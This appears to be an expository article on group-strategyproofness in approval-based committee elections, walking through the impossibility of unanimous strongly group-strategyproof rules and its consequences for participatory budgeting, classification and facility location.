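The dictatorial rule is not strongly group-strategyproof, because a dictator with several favourite committees can choose among them to help another voter. Suppose there are two seats, the dictator approves nobody and the other voter approves {c, d}. Alphabetical tie-breaking elects {a, b}. If the dictator votes for {c, d} instead, that committee wins. The dictator's true ballot is still at distance 2 from the winning committee, while the other voter's distance falls from 4 to 0.

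The refined serial rule, which lets later voters break the dictator's ties, is also weakly group-strategyproof. Everyone before the coalition's first member in the order votes honestly, so the same committees remain when her turn comes, whether or not the coalition manipulates. Her honest ballot already gets her the best of these committees, so she cannot gain.

But under the serial rule, one voter can still help another without losing anything herself. Suppose three voters cast {a}, {c} and {b}, in that order, to fill two seats. Voter 1 secures a seat for a, and voter 2 secures one for c. If voter 1 casts {a, b} instead, a and b win. Voter 1 still has her one approved winner, voter 3 now has one too, and voter 2 has lost hers.

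The serial rule is strongly group-strategyproof when there are only two voters, as Caragiannis and colleagues point out. Voter 1 gets one of her favourite committees, and voter 2 gets the one she likes best among those. Voter 1 therefore cannot gain, and voter 2 can gain only if voter 1 loses.

The serial rule's approximation ratio is at most 3 − 2/(k + 1), and no strategyproof rule can beat this bound in general. Requiring weak group-strategyproofness as well therefore does not worsen the best possible ratio, although the serial rule achieves that ratio by giving most of the power to one voter.

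### Exactly 3 − 2/(k + 1), or infinity

In 2010, Caragiannis and colleagues proved that a strongly group-strategyproof rule can have only two approximation ratios, 3 − 2/(k + 1) or infinity.

The upper bound comes from Pareto-efficiency. A rule with a finite ratio must be unanimous, meaning it elects k candidates whenever all voters approve exactly those k. If such a rule elected K when K′ was closer to some voter and no farther from any other, all the voters could approve exactly the candidates in K′ and get K′ elected, which would help at least one voter without hurting any. Strong group-strategyproofness forbids this, so the rule must be Pareto-efficient, and every Pareto-efficient rule has a ratio of at most 3 − 2/(k + 1).

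For the lower bound with two seats, suppose seven voters each approve a different one of seven candidates, a to g, and a and b win. The voter who approves only c now casts {c, d, e, f, g} instead. The committee {a, b} is at distance 7 from this new ballot, while any two candidates on it would form a committee within distance 3 of every ballot. A rule with a ratio below 7/3 must therefore elect at least one of these five candidates, say e. The voter who approves e then gains, and the voter who lied loses nothing, since c was not winning before.

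With k seats, the same argument uses 3k + 1 voters and 3k + 1 candidates. For 12 seats, it uses 37 candidates, whereas the counting argument for strategyproof rules needs 325.

The 2010 paper left open whether any rule achieves the finite value, and reported "several unsuccessful attempts in both directions".

### Why the ratio is infinite

Caragiannis, LeGrand, Markakis and Pountourakis settled the question in 2024 by proving that no strongly group-strategyproof rule is unanimous, so every such rule has an infinite ratio. Their proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which applies to elections where voters rank at least three candidates without ties and one candidate wins. Under the theorem, if every candidate can win and no voter can ever gain by misreporting, then one voter is a dictator, whose top choice always wins.

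The theorem doesn't apply directly to approval ballots, so Caragiannis and colleagues translate rankings into approvals. The proof is easiest to follow with one seat and three candidates, x, y and z.

1. **Pareto-efficiency.** Assume that a rule is unanimous and strongly group-strategyproof. By the argument above, it is also Pareto-efficient.
2. **Translation.** Replace each voter who ranks the candidates with two approval voters. One approves her top choice and the other approves her top two. The ranking x, y, z becomes the ballots {x} and {x, y}. Applying the approval rule to these ballots gives a winner for every set of rankings, and so defines a ranking rule.
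3. **Every candidate can win.** If every ranking puts x first, x is on every ballot and some voters approve only x. Pareto-efficiency then requires x to win.
4. **No ranking voter can gain by lying.** Suppose a voter with the ranking x, y, z could change the winner from z to y. Her two approval voters could then cast the ballots that match her false ranking. The one who approves {x, y} would gain, and the one who approves {x} would lose nothing. Strong group-strategyproofness forbids this. Weak group-strategyproofness would not, because only one of the two gains.
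5. **A dictator.** The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem now implies that the ranking rule has a dictator. Take three ranking voters, and call the dictator voter 1.

The last step uses this dictator to construct a coalition that can manipulate the approval rule. Each ranking voter has one approval voter who approves her top choice (1a, 2a and 3a) and another who approves her top two (1b, 2b and 3b).

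| Approval voter | First election | Second election | Third election |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | x | y | x, y |
| 2a | x | x | x |
| 3a | y | y | y |
| 1b, 2b and 3b | x, y | x, y | x, y |
| Winner | x | y | ? |

The first two elections are translations of rankings. Voter 1, the dictator, ranks x first in one and y first in the other, so x and y win those elections respectively. The third is not a translation of any rankings, but the approval rule must still choose a winner.

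Two voters can manipulate the rule whether or not x wins the third election. If x does not win, voter 1a can cast {x}, which produces the first election, where x wins. This makes voter 2a better off and voter 1a no worse off. If x does win, voter 1a can cast {y}, which produces the second election, where y wins. This makes voter 3a better off and again leaves voter 1a no worse off.

For k seats, the proof adds k − 1 dummy candidates whom all six voters approve. Pareto-efficiency guarantees them seats, which leaves one seat for x, y or z. The construction requires at least k + 2 candidates.

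The preprint of February 2024 gives the conditions as k ≤ m − 2 and at least six voters. A later version requires at least 3(m − k) voters, because its construction ranks every candidate who is not a dummy, which splits each ranking voter into m − k approval voters. But six voters are enough for any m, because the proof still works if it ranks only three candidates and leaves the others off every ballot. Pareto-efficiency then prevents those others from winning.

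### The remaining cases

Caragiannis and colleagues do not resolve the case of elections with three to five voters, and they describe the case k = m − 1 as "mysteriously open". When k = m − 1, the k − 1 dummy candidates leave only two others to rank, so the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which requires at least three, does not apply.

The impossibility also holds for k = m − 1, which this construction does not cover. Filling all seats but one means choosing a single loser, so swapping approvals and disapprovals again turns the election into one with a single seat. Any unanimous, strongly group-strategyproof rule for m − 1 seats would therefore give one for a single seat, which the theorem rules out when there are at least three candidates.

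A direct argument without the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem also covers three voters. Suppose there is one seat and the rule is Pareto-efficient and strongly group-strategyproof. A voter who approves nobody is indifferent to the result, so her naming candidates instead of leaving her ballot blank cannot make any other voter better off.

The notation (x, y, –) means an election in which voter 1 casts {x}, voter 2 casts {y} and voter 3 casts a blank ballot. By Pareto-efficiency, x or y wins. Suppose x wins.

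- Voter 3 can't help voter 2 by casting {y}, so x also wins (x, y, y).
- If y won (x, –, y), voter 2 could help voter 1 by casting {y}, because x wins (x, y, y). So x wins (x, –, y) too.

Repeating these two steps for the other arrangements shows that x wins whenever the ballots are one {x}, one {y} and one blank, regardless of who casts each ballot. x also wins when one ballot is {x} and two are {y}. In this sense x beats y. If y had won the first election, y would beat x in the same way.

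With three candidates, the results could form a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. The election (x, y, z) then has no possible winner. If y won, for example, x would have won had the voter who cast {z} left her ballot blank, so her vote would have helped the voter who cast {y}.

If there is no cycle, we can name the candidates so that x beats both others and y beats z.

| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Winner | Reason |
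|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x} | {z} | {y} | x | x beats y and z |
| {x, z} | {z} | {y} | z | Voter 1 could get x by casting {x}, so x or z must win, and only z is Pareto-efficient |
| {z} | {z} | {y} | y | y beats z |

In the last election, voter 1 can cast {x, z} and get z, the candidate she approves. The rule is therefore not even strategyproof.

Adding voters with blank ballots extends the argument to more voters, and adding dummy candidates to the three ballots extends it to more seats. So with at least three voters and three candidates, no unanimous rule is strongly group-strategyproof, whatever the committee size.

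With two candidates and one seat, by contrast, an exact minimax rule can be strongly group-strategyproof. One such rule, which breaks ties in favor of a, elects b if some voter approves only b and no voter approves only a, and otherwise elects a. Supporters of b can overturn a win for a only if every voter who approves only a changes their ballot, which would leave those voters worse off. Manjunath (2012), in *Group strategy-proofness and voting between two alternatives*, proved that with more than two voters, the only strongly group-strategyproof rules are constant rules and what he calls "consensus" rules.

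### Consequences outside committee elections

The impossibility carries over to other problems that amount to choosing k items out of m.

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which projects a city should fund. If all projects cost the same and the budget covers k of them, choosing the projects is the same as electing a committee. Caragiannis and colleagues conclude that no unanimous and strongly group-strategyproof method always funds as many projects as the budget allows.

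Their result assumes that residents may approve more projects than the city can afford, and they leave open the case where ballots must fit the budget. When the city can afford only one project, a suitable method does exist. Each resident names one project or none, and the city funds the highest project on a fixed list that anyone has named. A coalition can get a project lower on the list funded only if every supporter of the current winner abandons it, which would leave those supporters worse off. Nobody wants a project higher on the list, since otherwise someone would have named it.

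The second application is classification, where a computer program learns to label data points as positive or negative. Suppose exactly k points must be positive, as when a school has k places or a bank can grant k loans. Several agents each label all the points, and each wants the final labels to match her own as closely as possible. The points correspond to candidates, and an agent's positive labels correspond to her ballot. Even when all agents label the same k points positive, a strongly group-strategyproof method must sometimes choose a different set. The smallest possible total disagreement is then 0, so the method's ratio is infinite. Drawing a method at random from several strongly group-strategyproof ones doesn't help, because each fails in some such case.

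If every agent must label exactly k points positive, a dictatorship is strongly group-strategyproof. The dictator has only one favourite outcome, so she can't help another agent without getting a worse outcome herself.

The same distinction appears in facility location on a network. If the facility can go at any node, placing it at a dictator's position is strongly group-strategyproof and has a finite ratio. If only certain nodes are allowed, no strongly group-strategyproof method has a finite ratio on every network, whether the aim is to minimise the greatest distance or the total distance. The proof uses the hypercube of ballots as the network and allows the facility only at nodes with exactly k ones.

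### Does the strong notion ask too much?

The two notions differ only because voters can be indifferent between outcomes. If voters rank all outcomes strictly, any change in the result makes each voter better or worse off, so a coalition member who does not lose must gain. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026), in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, note that every dictatorship is group-strategyproof in that setting, because the dictator already has her top choice.

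Voters in committee elections are indifferent among many possible committees. The Game Theory Society's election had about 2.7 million possible councils, but a voter's satisfaction depended only on how many of her approved candidates won, a number between 0 and 12. For at least one of these numbers, she was indifferent among hundreds of thousands of councils.

Some problems have good strongly group-strategyproof rules even when some agents are indifferent. *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference* (De, Panda and Pramanik, 2026) considers a group choosing the level of a public good, such as spending on a park. Each agent either doesn't care about the level or has an ideal level and, on each side of it, prefers closer levels. The paper's rule fixes a target level in advance and chooses it if it lies between the lowest and highest ideal levels. Otherwise, the rule chooses the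 ideal level nearest the target. An indifferent agent who pretends to have an ideal level can only move the outcome towards the target and away from everyone else's ideal level, so she can't help anyone.

The strong notion can also be met despite indifference in housing markets, where agents trade houses and some houses are identical. Klaus (2026), in *On the difficulty of characterizing top trading cycles with identical houses*, shows that the strong notion there is equivalent to strategyproofness plus the condition that an agent who changes her report without changing her own welfare must not change anyone else's. Standard trading rules meet both conditions. By contrast, *Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations* (2020) points out that the strong notion can be unattainable when agents share goods that each of them either values or does not.

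A voter who gains nothing from the outcome may still lie to return a favour or because someone has paid her, and even a small payment is enough if the lie doesn't make the outcome worse for her. This weakens the objection that the strong notion guards against unlikely behaviour. De and colleagues argue for considering only pairs, because two people can coordinate far more easily than many. If we assume Pareto-efficiency, the impossibility for committee elections still holds under this restriction, because the three-voter argument then uses only pairs and single voters.

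What a coalition needs to know depends on the rule. Under minisum, A and B have to know how many approvals each candidate will get. Under k-completion, the dictator needs to know only which candidates her friend likes, because she controls the result whatever the others do. The rules that best resist weak coalitions therefore also make a favour easiest to arrange. Arribillaga and colleagues study manipulations that benefit every member of a coalition and that the coalition can recognise without knowing how outsiders will vote. Under plurality voting with at least three candidates and three voters, the smallest coalition with such a manipulation contains at least half the voters.

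A stronger objection is that a rule gets an infinite ratio if it fails unanimity in a single election, even if the committee it elects differs from the unanimous choice by only one member. The impossibility does not rule out a good additive guarantee, such as a maximum distance of at most OPT plus a small constant, and Caragiannis and colleagues leave that question open. Every committee of size k satisfies the trivial guarantee of OPT + 2k, so a rule that ignores the ballots and always elects the same committee achieves it and is strongly group-strategyproof.

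The case for requiring weak group-strategyproofness is stronger, because every member of a coalition that violates it has a reason to take part. Durand, Mathieu and Noirie argue that such manipulations matter even if everyone votes sincerely, because voters may discover afterwards that a coalition could have got a result all its members preferred. They cite left-wing voters in France's 2002 presidential election as an example. Voters can have the same regret under minisum, while k-completion and the serial rule avoid this by relying on a dictator. Caragiannis and colleagues leave open the problem of characterising all weakly group-strategyproof rules, which they expect to be more challenging.
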